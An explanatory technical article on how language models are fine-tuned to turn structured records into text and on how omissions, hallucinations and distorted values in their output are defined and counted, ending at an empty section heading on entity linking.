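# Hallucination and omission in fine-tuned language models that verbalise structured data, and how to measure them

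## How language models are fine-tuned to put structured data into words

Data-to-text generation produces natural-language text from structured data, such as a row of a table or a handful of facts from a database. Its uses include weather forecasts, sports reports, medical diagnostic reports and the replies of dialogue systems. Early systems used rules that experts wrote for each domain. Developers now usually use a language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. They can fine-tune such a model by training it further on examples of one task, in this case structured records paired with texts that describe them. The output is usually fluent but less reliably accurate, since fine-tuned models sometimes omit content from the record and sometimes add content that is not in it.

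### Three kinds of record

A record is the structured input, and its simplest form is a list of attributes with a value for each. The running example is a restaurant:

| Attribute | Value |
|---|---|
| name | The Waterman |
| type | restaurant |
| price range | high |
| area | riverside |
| family-friendly | yes |
| near | Raja Indian Cuisine |

The sentence "The Waterman is a high-priced, family-friendly restaurant by the riverside, near Raja Indian Cuisine" states all six values and nothing else. The attributes follow those of E2E, a collection of restaurant descriptions presented in *The E2E Dataset* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2017). Dialogue researchers call such a list of attributes and values a meaning representation, and they often add a dialogue act, a label for the purpose of the utterance. In ViGGO, a dataset about video games (Juraska, Bowden and Walker, 2019), one record has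 the act "give opinion", the game SpellForce 3 and the rating "poor". The matching text calls the game "one of the worst games I've ever played". A text can therefore state a value without repeating the word in the record, so automatic checking takes more than a search for matching strings.

Tables are the second common form. *Table-to-Text* (Bao, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a row from a Wikipedia table on the Singapore Cup, a football competition. The annotator's sentence states the year, 1997, and the champion, Singapore Armed Forces, but omits the runner-up column. A cell means little without its column header, and a table often means little without its title. Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined 100 sentences from their table dataset, *ToTTo*, and found that 82 needed the title of the Wikipedia page. One describes the sprinter Gabriele Becker, whose name is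 in the page title but not in the results table.

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, predicate and object. Two triples about the astronaut John E Blaha, from Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues (2017), in *Creating Training Corpora for NLG Micro-Planning*, look like this:

- John E Blaha | birthPlace | San Antonio
- John E Blaha | occupation | Fighter pilot

Unlike a flat list of attributes, triples can also form chains, in which the object of one triple is the subject of the next. For example, one triple can link an airport to Abilene, the city it serves, and another can link Abilene to Texas, the state it is part of.

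For simple records, these forms differ mainly in notation. *DART* (Nan, Radev and colleagues, 2020) turns restaurant records into triples by making the restaurant's name the subject of every other attribute. The Waterman's record becomes five triples, including "The Waterman | price range | high". *TabGenie* (Kasner, Garanina and colleagues, 2023), a software toolkit, instead stores 16 datasets as tables, using two columns for attribute-value pairs and three for triples.

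### From record to string

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) as its input, so developers flatten the record into a string, a step that the literature calls linearisation. For the running example the string might be:

`name[The Waterman], type[restaurant], price range[high], area[riverside], family-friendly[yes], near[Raja Indian Cuisine]`

*GraSAME* (2024) puts a special marker before each subject, predicate and object in a triple, and starts the input string with the task description "translate graph to English" to match the input format of Google's T5 models. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) writes each graph out in JSON, CSV and Markdown, because its models are later tested on data in those formats. There is no standard way to convert structured data into input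 text, and Kasner and colleagues complain that custom code for this step leads to discrepancies between studies.

How much of a table the model is given can greatly affect its output. Parikh and colleagues trained the same kind of model on either whole tables or only the relevant cells and their headers. They scored the outputs with BLEU, which measures the overlap in short word sequences between a generated text and human-written ones. The model scored 43.9 with the shorter version and 26.8 with the full table, although the full table contained everything in the shorter version. Removing the page and section titles from the shorter version lowered its score by seven points.

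Research datasets also tend to have shorter records than data from the field. In *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation*, Mahapatra and Garain (2024) count an average of about 27 tokens per flattened E2E record. The weather records that Song and colleagues take from a public service average 3,294 tokens.

### What the training objective rewards

Fine-tuning needs pairs, each with a record *s* and a reference text *r*, normally one that a person wrote to describe the record. At every position in the reference text, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, given the record and the reference words so far. The product of the probabilities of the actual tokens is the probability of the whole reference text:

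p(r | s) = p(r₁ | s) × p(r₂ | r₁, s) × … × p(rₙ | r₁ … rₙ₋₁, s)

Training adjusts the model's weights to make this product larger. In practice the software minimises the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum with one term per token:

loss = −log p(r₁ | s) − log p(r₂ | r₁, s) − … − log p(rₙ | r₁ … rₙ₋₁, s)

Bao and colleagues used this objective for a small recurrent network in 2018, and Song and colleagues used it for the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in 2026.

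Suppose the reference text for the running example begins "The Waterman is an expensive restaurant". After "an", a model that gives "expensive" a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69 at that word, and a model that gives it 0.01 incurs a loss of 4.6. "High-priced" would have been just as true, but giving it probability does not lower the loss. No term in the formula compares the text with the record. The model's predictions are conditioned on the record, but this lowers the loss only as far as the record helps to predict the writer's next word. If the writer left out the price range, the training objective also favours leaving it out.

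During training, the words before each prediction always come from the reference text, but when the model is in use, it generates those words itself, so an early mistake becomes part of the context for every later word.

The reference texts can also be written by a model. Song and colleagues used a large model, already fine-tuned on human-written pairs, to describe records from new domains. They then trained models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on those descriptions. The loss is the same as with human-written texts, so the small models are trained to reproduce any mistakes in the large model's descriptions.

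### Full fine-tuning and adapters

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Kale and Rastogi (2020), in *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks*, fully fine-tuned T5 models of 60 million to 3 billion parameters and found that fine-tuning on flattened records beat more elaborate systems with separate planning stages. They trained for at most 5,000 steps on triples and kept the version of the model with the best BLEU score on held-out data, so both the loss and the selection depended on resemblance to reference texts.

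Memory limits the full fine-tuning of larger models, because it has to store a gradient and the optimiser's running averages for each weight as well as the weight itself. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this extra storage by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the addition is the product of two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns. The model then computes with W + BA, usually with a constant factor on BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank r is 16, W has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have 131,072, less than 1% as many. QLoRA, the quantised variant, also stores each frozen weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which cuts the memory for these weights to about a quarter.

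Mahapatra and Garain fully fine-tuned their smaller models, T5 and BART, and used QLoRA for the larger BLOOM, OPT and Llama 2 models, up to 13 billion parameters, on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card. Any difference between T5 and Llama 2 in their results may therefore come partly from the training method. In the follow-up, *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size* (2025), Mahapatra, Roy and Garain avoided this problem by training every model, from 70 million to 13 billion parameters, with QLoRA adapters of rank 16. Adapters remain current practice; Song and colleagues, for example, use LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-27B.

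A developer can also skip fine-tuning and describe the task in a prompt. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) prompts the model to express every triple, add no facts and preserve all numbers and dates. A fine-tuned model that receives only the flattened record has no such instructions, so it has to learn from the training pairs what a text must contain.

### From probabilities to text

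A trained model gives a probability for each possible next token, and a decoding strategy uses these probabilities to produce a text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts, extends each, and outputs the best complete one. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to its probability, usually from only the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling) or the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total (nucleus sampling).

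Sampling can pick a wrong value even when the model ranks the right one first. Kale and Rastogi decoded greedily in most of their tests, and Mahapatra and Garain used beam search with five candidates. Mahapatra and colleagues used nucleus sampling for their main results in 2025, so the figures in the two Mahapatra studies are not directly comparable. Juraska and colleagues used beam search to generate ten candidate texts for each record, then re-ranked them by how many of the record's values a set of hand-written rules could find in the text.

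### The datasets, and how much of a record a text must state

Six datasets recur in the research. The sizes below come from the papers that introduced them, except for WebNLG (Gardent and colleagues), where the size is Song and colleagues' count for version 3.0.

| Dataset | Record | Domain | Pairs of record and text | What the text should state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E | 3 to 8 attributes | Restaurants | 50,602 | All useful values; writers could skip unimportant ones |
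| ViGGO | 1 to 8 attributes and a dialogue act | Video games | 6,900 | Every value |
| WebNLG | 1 to 7 triples in the 2017 release | 16 categories of DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia | 39,890 (training part) | Every triple |
| DART | Set of triples | Wikipedia tables, plus WebNLG and E2E | 82,191 | Every triple |
| WikiTableText | One table row | Wikipedia, any topic | 13,318 | At least two cells |
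| ToTTo | Table with highlighted cells | Wikipedia, any topic | 120,761 (training part) | The highlighted cells |

About 85% of DART's pairs come from WebNLG and a corrected version of E2E, so good results on all three datasets are only partly independent.

WebNLG has the strictest rule. Gardent and colleagues asked five crowd workers several questions about each text, including whether it contained "all and only the information from the data", and rejected any text that received three negative answers to the same question. ViGGO's makers also allowed no omissions, reasoning that a record without context gives no grounds for leaving anything out. WikiTableText has the loosest rule. Its writers could choose any cells from the row as long as they used at least two. A sentence that gives only The Waterman's name and price range would be acceptable under that rule but would fail WebNLG's.

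ToTTo lies between the two. Its median table has 87 cells, three of them highlighted by an annotator, and the model receives the highlighting as part of its input. The selection is therefore fixed before the model starts, but it depends on judgement. Three annotators working on the same table chose exactly the same cells 74% of the time. E2E is awkward because its writers decided for themselves what was unimportant, and the records don't show those decisions. The first system that Novikova and colleagues tested on it nevertheless penalised every text that left out a value.

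Source-reference divergence is disagreement between a record and its reference text. The text may add, omit or change information. One E2E record, reproduced in *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026), describes a cheap pub with English food, but its reference text mentions "delicious Tuscan Beef" at £10.50. Another record describes a coffee shop by the riverside with prices under £20, but one of its reference texts places the shop in the city centre and omits the price. Novikova and colleagues checked 50 pairs by hand and found that the text omitted content in 22% of them and added content in 18%. Parikh and colleagues nonetheless list E2E's texts as "clean" in their comparison of datasets.

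Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, published a corrected version of the E2E dataset. They left the texts unchanged and used a pattern-matching script to change the records to fit them. The script made at least one mistake in 39 of the 200 pairs they checked. It is not always clear which version a study used. Mahapatra and Garain cite the original dataset but report 36,856 pairs, which is the total in TabGenie, one of their two data sources. TabGenie's training set has 33,525 pairs, the same number as the corrected dataset's training set, so their models probably learned from the corrected records.

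## What counts as an omission, a hallucination or a distorted value

A missing value is an error only if the task required it, so the definitions have to begin with the required content. Let R be the set of values that the text must state, S the set of all values in the record, and T the set of values that the text does state. Then:

omissions = R − T (required values that the text does not state)

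hallucinations = T − S (stated values that are not in the record)

Suppose a model writes, "The Waterman is a cheap, family-friendly restaurant with a garden, near Raja Indian Cuisine." If the task requires all six values in the record, the omissions are the high price range and the riverside area. The hallucinations are the cheap price range and the garden.

In WebNLG, R and S are the same set, because the text must state every triple. In ToTTo, R contains the highlighted cells and S could be the whole table, so that mentioning an unhighlighted cell would count as neither error. But if the model received only the highlighted cells, that value was not in its input. For tasks that fix the selection in advance, Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, recommend the stricter reading, which compares the text with the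 selected facts only. Where the system chooses its own content, as in WikiTableText, they would check only for hallucinations, since there is no fixed R.

The members of these sets have to be whole facts, such as "price range = high", because comparing values alone can miss errors. One WebNLG record about ajoblanco, a Spanish dish, names Felipe VI as the leader of Spain and Susana Díaz as the leader of Andalusia. A text that swapped the two leaders would still contain every name in the record. *Neural Pipeline for Zero-Shot Data-to-Text Generation* (2022), which reports a manual check of 100 outputs, counts such errors separately as "incorrect fact merging". All the systems in that study wrongly merged unrelated facts on WebNLG. Their E2E outputs were generally consistent, probably because every fact in an E2E record is about the same restaurant.

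### One wrong value, one error or two

The wrong price in the example is both an omission, because the text leaves out the true price range, and a hallucination, because it gives a false one. Both labels are correct, but adding omissions and hallucinations together counts the same mistake twice.

Several schemes avoid this with a third category. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), the report on a competition between systems trained on E2E, counts a low price range in place of a high one as a single "value error". *Maximizing Stylistic Control and Semantic Accuracy in NLG* (2019) calls the same thing a substitution. Both use these counts to compute a slot error rate, the number of errors divided by the number of values in the record. A more recent scheme comes from Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, who fine-tune language models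 to label each triple in a record as correct, incorrect or omitted, and to list any extra triples that they find in the text. The faulty sentence about The Waterman comes out as follows:

| Scheme | Cheap instead of high | No riverside | Added garden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set definition | Omission and hallucination | Omission | Hallucination | 4 |
| *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* | Value error | Missed | Added | 3 |
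| *Maximizing Stylistic Control and Semantic Accuracy in NLG* | Substitution | Deletion | Hallucination | 3 |
| Efimov-Zhang and colleagues | Incorrect | Omitted | Extra | 3 |

The two schemes from 2019 also count repetitions as errors. The set definition can't, because a set contains each value at most once.

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues give a wrong value only one label, but it lowers both precision and recall. In their example, a record has five triples about Marie Curie. The text gives her birthplace as Krakow instead of Warsaw, leaves out the year of her death, and adds that she moved to Paris and that her husband was Pierre Curie. Three triples are therefore correct, one is incorrect, one is omitted and two are extra. Precision is the share of the text's claims that the record supports, here 3 / (3 + 1 + 2) = 0.5. Recall, or coverage, is the share of the record that the text states correctly,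 here 3 / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6. The set definition gives the same two figures, since the text makes six claims, the record contains five triples, and three are in both. The schemes therefore differ in their error totals but agree on precision and coverage.

They can still disagree about which errors are omissions. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues label a triple incorrect if the text gets one of its three elements wrong or swaps subject and object. For example, "Confucius was born in Korea" is an incorrect version of a triple that gives Shandong as the birthplace. They treat the triple as omitted if two or more elements are wrong, on the grounds that it is no longer recognisable. By this rule, "Berlin is the capital of Germany" omits the triple "Paris | capital of | France".

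Researchers may also use fewer categories when they compare a metric with older human judgements. The human labels for E2E outputs distinguish only "ok", "missing" and "added", so Efimov-Zhang and colleagues count an incorrect triple as missing. If a text's only error is that it wrongly calls The Waterman cheap, this conversion records missing information but no added information.

### Copy errors

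A model often has to copy a name or number into the text unchanged, and failing to do so is a copy error. *Sound Natural* (Einolghozati, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) put these errors in a separate class. The task was to turn a request to a virtual assistant into a message, so that "message Brad and ask if he has my keys" becomes "do you have my keys". The input is a sentence instead of a record, but most of its words have to appear in the message. The class "semantic error" covered both invented and omitted content, while "copy-related error" covered mostly proper nouns that the model had not reproduced exactly.

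For a fine-tuned BART model, 24% of the outputs that differed from the annotators' versions had copy-related errors, 4% had semantic errors, and 59% were acceptable alternatives. With a mechanism that encouraged BART to copy words from the input, the share with copy-related errors fell to 8% and the share with semantic errors rose to 14%. This is weak evidence that copying causes semantic errors. The test set had about 600 messages and the models matched the annotators on nearly 90% of them, so if the analysis used that set, one percentage point is less than one message. The researchers also recorded only the most prominent error in each output, so a message with a misspelt name and a missing clause would count towards only one class.

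A separate class for distorted values is unnecessary under the set definition. A misspelt name counts as both an omission of the right name and a hallucination of the wrong one, while a dropped name counts only as an omission. The separate class does add a hint about the cause, since the model had the right value in its input and failed to reproduce it.

*Generation Challenges* (2021), which describes a competition to find mistakes in generated basketball reports, makes a similar distinction between copying a number wrongly and calculating it wrongly. Saying that a player scored 20 points when the table lists 10 is a copying error, while a wrong half-time score is a calculation error if the table lists only the score for each quarter. Both kinds were common among the 474 number errors that annotators found in 60 texts.

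### Contradicted and unsupported content

The price and the garden in the faulty sentence are both hallucinations, but the record contradicts only the price. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls content that contradicts the source an intrinsic hallucination, and content that the source neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic one. In its basketball example, the table gives the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 5 losses. A text that gives them 18 wins and 4 losses contains an intrinsic hallucination. "Houston has won two straight games" is extrinsic, because the table has no information about earlier games.

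An intrinsic hallucination usually comes with an omission, since the false value replaces a true one, while an extrinsic hallucination usually occurs without an omission. This rule fails for attributes that can have several values. If a record gives one home for a person and the text gives another, the person may have two homes, and the record alone isn't enough to tell whether the text is wrong.

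Extrinsic content may well be true. Ji and colleagues note that it can be helpful as background, but they also report that data-to-text research has very little tolerance for it. The basketball reports in *Generation Challenges* suggest why. Some systems wrote about a team's next game, which was not in their data, and usually got the opponent and the day wrong.

Definitions of these terms vary between papers. Some authors use "hallucination" only for unsupported content and count contradictions separately, which can change the result of a comparison. *Data-to-text Generation by Splicing Together Nearest Neighbors* (2021) compares a model that assembles text from pieces of existing descriptions with a more conventional one. In 50 biographies from each, the first model had 6 hallucinations, 6 explicit contradictions and 3 contradictions of information that was only implicit in the table. The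 second had 5, 1 and 0. The two models hallucinate at about the same rate by that paper's definition, but by the definition of Ji and colleagues, which includes contradictions, the first has 15 hallucinations and the second 6.

*Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* (2023) also separates hallucinations from contradictions, but adds an exception. Annotators were not to count content as hallucinated if it could be reasonably inferred from the triples, which the guidelines define as being absent from the triples but present in the reference text. This makes annotation more consistent, but it relies on the reference texts being accurate. Under this rule, a model that added "delicious Tuscan Beef" to the E2E record of the cheap English pub would not be hallucinating, because the human writer had invented the same dish.

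The meaning of "extrinsic" has also shifted. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, keeps the older sense, in which an extrinsic statement may be accurate. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, uses the word for output that is inconsistent with the training data or reality. That definition suits a chatbot that answers questions from memory, but it fits data-to-text generation poorly because it excludes true statements that have no basis in the record. Song and colleagues avoid both words in the instructions for their automatic judge, a language model that marks errors in generated texts. They call a wrong birth year an "incorrect fact" and a nationality that the data do not mention "not checkable", a label that does not imply the statement is false.

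### Distorted values

Some values reach the text in a damaged but recognisable form. Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2024), in *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models*, call this distortion. Their example is a record about Nurhan Atasoy with five triples:

- Nurhan Atasoy | award | State Award for Superior Achievement
- Istanbul | population density | 2691.0
- Nurhan Atasoy | residence | Turkey
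- Nurhan Atasoy | birthPlace | Reşadiye
- Nurhan Atasoy | residence | Istanbul

A fine-tuned BART model wrote that "Guran Ataturk", born in Reşadiye and based in Istanbul, had won the "State Award for Superior_Excellence". It also gave the correct population density for Istanbul. Of the six names and numbers in the record, the annotators marked Turkey as omitted and the names of the person and the award as distorted. An automatic detector flagged Turkey and the person's name but missed the change to the award's name.

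The score here depends heavily on the unit of counting. Faille and colleagues judge each name or number once, so three of the six are correct. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues judge whole triples, and the damaged name is the subject of four of the five. Under their written rule, the birthplace and the Istanbul residence count as incorrect because one element in each is wrong. The award and the Turkish residence count as omitted because two elements in each do not match the text. Only the population density triple is correct.

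The annotators' instructions allow for ordinary variation. "May 27th 1703" is a correct mention of 1703-05-27, and "Appleton" is enough for "Appleton, Wisconsin". A text can also omit accents and bracketed notes that distinguish things with the same name. Rounding is acceptable too, since the instructions give "125 m" as a valid form of 125,800 mm (125.8 m). Leaving out a detail such as the state is acceptable, but changing it is a distortion, as when "St. Louis, Missouri" becomes "St Louis, Mississippi".

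Distortion covers errors with very different consequences. The examples in Faille and colleagues include "Donosan Bears" for the Doosan Bears, a misspelling that many readers would notice or understand anyway. They also include 1996 for 1997 and 1777539 for 177539, which no reader could detect without the record. These numerical errors look the same as substitutions in the other schemes, and the boundary between distortion and substitution is unclear. It is useful to distinguish substitution, which replaces the right value with a different plausible one, from distortion in the narrow sense, which damages the form of the right value. The set definition treats both as an omission plus a hallucination.

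### Harmless and serious omissions

The set definition gives every missing value the same weight, though some matter far more than others. Andrejczuk, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Table-To-Text generation and pre-training with TABT5*, tried to separate them. They adapted T5 to tables, fine-tuned it on ToTTo, and classified a random sample of 80 of its errors by hand. Their main classes were:

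- **Paraphrase:** the text means the same as the reference text.
- **Acceptable:** the content is correct, but details are missing that do not affect the meaning.
- **Wrong through missing information:** the missing details change the meaning or are essential for understanding it.
- **Hallucination:** the text contradicts the source or goes beyond it.
- **Other wrong answers:** for example, a miscalculated sum, or two swapped names that change the meaning.

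A further class covered grammatical errors. Paraphrases made up 55% of the sample, so more than half of these "errors" were not errors in content. Adding the acceptable texts, which had harmless omissions, brought the share to 72.5%, which implies that there were about 14 such texts among the 80. One of them described a German television show and its host, Günther Jauch, but left out the year. A text with a serious omission put a place in the London borough of Wandsworth in Zone 2 but left out Zone 3, the other half of the value. This is misleading because a reader would take Zone 2 to be the complete answer.

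The distinction is useful but depends on the annotator's idea of what a reader needs. A missing year may be harmless in a sentence about a television show but serious in a patient's medical history. Judgements about hallucinations are similarly uncertain. The researchers regard about half of the hallucinations as "not severe" because the text is close in meaning to the reference text and only names the wrong entity. For example, it might name the Washington Wizards instead of the Washington Huskies, and anyone who relied on it would attribute the facts to the wrong team.

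### Hard cases

The set definition assumes that everyone can tell whether a text states a value. Entailment provides a test. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A text states a required value if it entails that value, and the record supports a claim if it entails that claim. Dušek and Kasner built an automatic metric on these two checks and compared its results with those of a pattern-matching script written for E2E. They read 100 cases where the two disagreed, and in 18 of them both were wrong or the right answer was unclear.

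"Child-friendly" is an ordinary way to express "family-friendly = yes", and a person can easily see that the text states the value. Detecting such paraphrases automatically is harder. The E2E script wrongly reported an omission when a text offered food "for all the family", probably because nobody had added that phrase to its patterns.

Negated values are harder to judge. If the record has "family-friendly = no", then "not family-friendly" is correct, but many E2E texts use "adult only". That phrase passes the first check, because a place that admits only adults is not family-friendly. It fails the second, because a place can be unsuitable for families without excluding children. Strictly, the stronger claim is a hallucination, but Dušek and Kasner report that E2E researchers generally accept it. Negation can also mislead a simple word search. If the record has "family-friendly = yes" and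 the text has "not family-friendly", a search for "family-friendly" finds a match even though the text contradicts the record.

"French pub" is a doubtful way to say that a pub serves French food, because "French" could also describe the pub's owners, style or location. Dušek and Kasner found a similar case, "a moderate restaurant" for a restaurant with a moderate price range. The entailment model accepted the phrase but the script reported an omission, and they listed it among the cases that are hard to interpret. Since the text must convey a whole fact, a sensible test is whether a reader without the record would learn the attribute as well as the value. "French pub" fails that test, so under a strict count "food = French" is an omission.

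Sometimes one value implies another. The text about "Guran Ataturk" mentioned Istanbul but not Turkey, and the annotators marked an omission, although a reader who knows that Istanbul is in Turkey can work out the country of residence. Faille and colleagues asked whether the name itself appeared in the text. An entailment check instead tests whether the fact follows from the text, so it might accept this one. Conversely, if a record gives only Istanbul and the text adds Turkey, whether that is a hallucination depends on how much general knowledge the checker may use. Annotators need a rule for this before they begin, or they will make different assumptions.

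Most of these schemes count a true fact that is absent from the record as a hallucination. If a record covers only Albert Einstein's private life and the text adds that he developed the theory of relativity, Efimov-Zhang and colleagues label this as extra. This strict rule is more practical than a lenient one, as long as nobody reads the resulting count as a count of false statements. Although a true addition may be useful, someone checking the text against the record cannot tell it from an invented one, and there may be no other source to consult about a local restaurant or a patient.

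Vague praise raises a similar problem. One E2E output called a restaurant "beautiful", though nothing in the record supported this. The script missed the word because E2E has no attribute for beauty, while the entailment model probably counted it as a hallucination. A checker that works from a fixed list of attributes cannot find content outside that list, so its T is smaller than the full set of claims in the text.

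The last case is a correct calculation. From 18 wins and 5 losses, a text can conclude that the Rockets have played 23 games. The number 23 is not in the table, so the formula T − S marks it as a hallucination, and a literal reading of the "extra" label gives the same result. Other schemes are more sensible. Andrejczuk and colleagues list only wrong sums and counts as errors. Song and colleagues reserve "not checkable" for facts that nobody can check in the data, and anyone can check this one by adding two numbers. The definition needs a small repair:

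hallucinations = T − C(S)

Here C(S) contains the values in the record and everything that follows from them, including the results of arithmetic. Whether it also includes general knowledge, such as the location of Istanbul, depends on the annotation rules.

### Is an omission unfaithful?

Authors also disagree about whether omitting something makes a text unfaithful to its source. Ji and colleagues define faithfulness as staying consistent with and truthful to the source, and call it the opposite of hallucination. By that definition, "The Waterman is a restaurant" is faithful, even though it leaves out four of the six values. Mahapatra and Garain also distinguish omission from unfaithfulness. They use "informativeness" for how well a text conveys the record's essential content, and "faithfulness" for whether it avoids incorrect or irrelevant facts.

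*HAD* (2025), which presents language models for detecting hallucinations, lists "information omission" as a type of hallucination, alongside baseless information and self-contradiction. Dušek and Kasner use the broader term "semantic accuracy", which requires a text to state all the facts in the record and only those facts. This term lets them treat an incomplete text as inaccurate without calling the omission a hallucination.

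Because of this disagreement, a published hallucination rate has to be read alongside the definition behind it. Ji and colleagues do not count omissions as hallucinations, so a system with a low rate by their definition can still omit many values. *HAD* does count them, so a high rate by its definition could consist largely of omissions. The method of marking errors also matters. Song and colleagues ask their judge to identify the wrong words in the text, which cannot be done for a missing value.

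## Counting errors value by value

The most direct way to measure omissions and hallucinations is to look for each value of the record in the text and count what is missing, added or wrong. Dividing the count by the size of the record gives the slot error rate. Dušek and colleagues define it as:

slot error rate = (missing + added + wrong values) / (values in the record)

Suppose a model writes, "The Waterman is a high priced restaurant in the city centre near Raja Indian Cuisine." The check goes through the record one row at a time:

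| Attribute | Record | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| name | The Waterman | The Waterman | Correct |
| type | restaurant | restaurant | Correct |
| price range | high | high | Correct |
| area | riverside | city centre | Wrong |
| family-friendly | yes | – | Missing |
| near | Raja Indian Cuisine | Raja Indian Cuisine | Correct |

One value is missing and one is wrong, so the rate is 2/6, or 33%. The set definition counts the wrong area twice, which makes the rate 3/6, or 50%.

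Published versions of the formula also treat repetitions and additions differently. Dušek and colleagues ignore repetitions, while *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* counts them. *Attention Is Indeed All You Need* (2021) lists missed, incorrect and repeated mentions but has no separate class for additions. Suppose the text about The Waterman continues, "It is expensive and serves French food." The word "expensive" repeats the price range, and the record has no value for food. The rates are now:

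| Rule | Errors counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dušek and colleagues | Missing, wrong, added | 3/6 |
| *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* | Missing, wrong, added, repeated | 4/6 |
| *Attention Is Indeed All You Need* | Missing, wrong, repeated | 3/6 |
| Set definition | Two omissions, two hallucinations | 4/6 |

Equal error rates can therefore reflect different kinds of error. Repetition is also mostly a fault of style. In an example from *Learning from Mistakes* (2020), a study of dialogue generation, a restaurant text praises both the "good ambiance" and the "good decor", which expresses the same value twice but tells the reader nothing false.

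The slot error rate can exceed 100%, because added values count in the numerator but not in the denominator. If a text gets both values of a two-value record wrong and adds a third, its rate is 150%.

### Errors per value and errors per text

Many texts can contain errors even when the error rate per value is low, since a text with seven values has seven chances to go wrong. Dušek and colleagues report both figures for TGen, a small recurrent network that served as the baseline in the E2E competition. The test set had 630 records with 4,352 values. The plain version of TGen made about 694 errors, averaged over five training runs, for a slot error rate of 15.9%. Only 192 of its 630 texts (31%) had no errors. A second version generated several candidates and chose the one that a classifier scored as closest to the record. Its slot error rate was 4.3%, but 21% of its texts still had at least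 one error.

If each value goes wrong independently with probability e, the share of texts with n values that contain an error is:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

The test records have 6.9 values on average. For the plain version, the formula predicts that 70% of texts are faulty, which is almost exactly the observed share. For the second version, it predicts 26%, but the observed share was 21%, so that version's errors were somewhat more likely to occur in the same texts. With eight values per record, an error rate of 1% per value would make about 8% of the texts faulty. The share of faulty texts is more useful for deciding whether to publish texts unchecked, while the rate per value is better for comparing datasets with records of different lengths.

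### Hand-written patterns for closed domains

All these formulas require a way to recognise a value in a text. This is easiest in a closed domain, where the attributes and most of their values come from a short list. According to *e2e nlg*, a dataset description from the text-generation benchmark project GEM, E2E has eight attributes. Area has two possible values, venue type has three and price range has six. Restaurant names and landmarks are more varied, but they usually appear in the text exactly as in the record.

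The script by Dušek and colleagues has a set of regular expressions for each value. These are search patterns that can cover several wordings at once. For instance, `city cent(re|er)` matches both the British and the American spelling. The script runs all the patterns over the text, lists the attributes and values it finds, and compares that list with the record. In the sentence about The Waterman, it would find "area = city centre" where the record has "area = riverside", and report a wrong value. Because it searches for every value in the domain, it can also detect when the text mentions French food and the record does not.

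A simpler tool, the Slug2Slug aligner, searches only for the values in the record. Dušek and Kasner compared both tools with expert labels on two sets of texts: 200 that people had written for E2E and 400 that versions of TGen had generated. The precision and recall they report imply these counts:

| Tool | Texts | Faulty texts found | Correct texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2E script | Human-written | 80 of 80 | 23 of 120 |
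| Slug2Slug aligner | Human-written | 44 of 80 | 11 of 120 |
| E2E script | TGen | 38 of 38 | 2 of 362 |
| Slug2Slug aligner | TGen | 38 of 38 | 0 of 362 |

Both tools did far better on TGen's texts, probably because the model kept to common phrases that the patterns covered. The aligner missed 36 faulty human texts, at least partly because it does not check for additions. This did not hurt its results on TGen's texts, whose errors were nearly all omissions.

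The script's near-perfect result may not carry over to other models. Dušek and Kasner also ran it on 13,230 texts from 21 systems and compared its results with those of their entailment metric. The results differed for 7% of the texts, or 9% when the kind of error also had to match. In 45 of 100 sampled disagreements, the script was wrong and the metric was right. This suggests that the script misjudged at least 3 to 4% of the texts, several times its error rate on TGen alone. It would probably make even more errors on text from large fine-tuned models that vary their wording more than TGen does.

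A script also cannot detect the errors its own rules miss. Dušek and colleagues used theirs to correct the E2E records, so the same script gives the corrected dataset a slot error rate of zero. However, *E2E Refined Dataset* (2022) lists 10,293 remaining labelling errors in the training part, which has 33,525 pairs. Nearly all are insertions and substitutions. Some may come from different labelling conventions, but there are too many to take the zero literally.

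Human labels also have problems. In the E2E competition, one system filled in hand-written templates that covered every attribute. The script found no errors in its texts, while crowd workers reported added content in 19% of them and missing content in 7%. Dušek and Kasner consider the crowd ratings unreliable because the ratings overestimate the number of errors, so they tested their metric on the competition texts against the script's results.

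The main drawback of hand-written patterns is the labour they require. The aligner in *Attention Is Indeed All You Need* took dozens of hours to develop, but it covers three datasets, and the paper reports that it identifies errors about as well as people do.

### Entity linking for open domains

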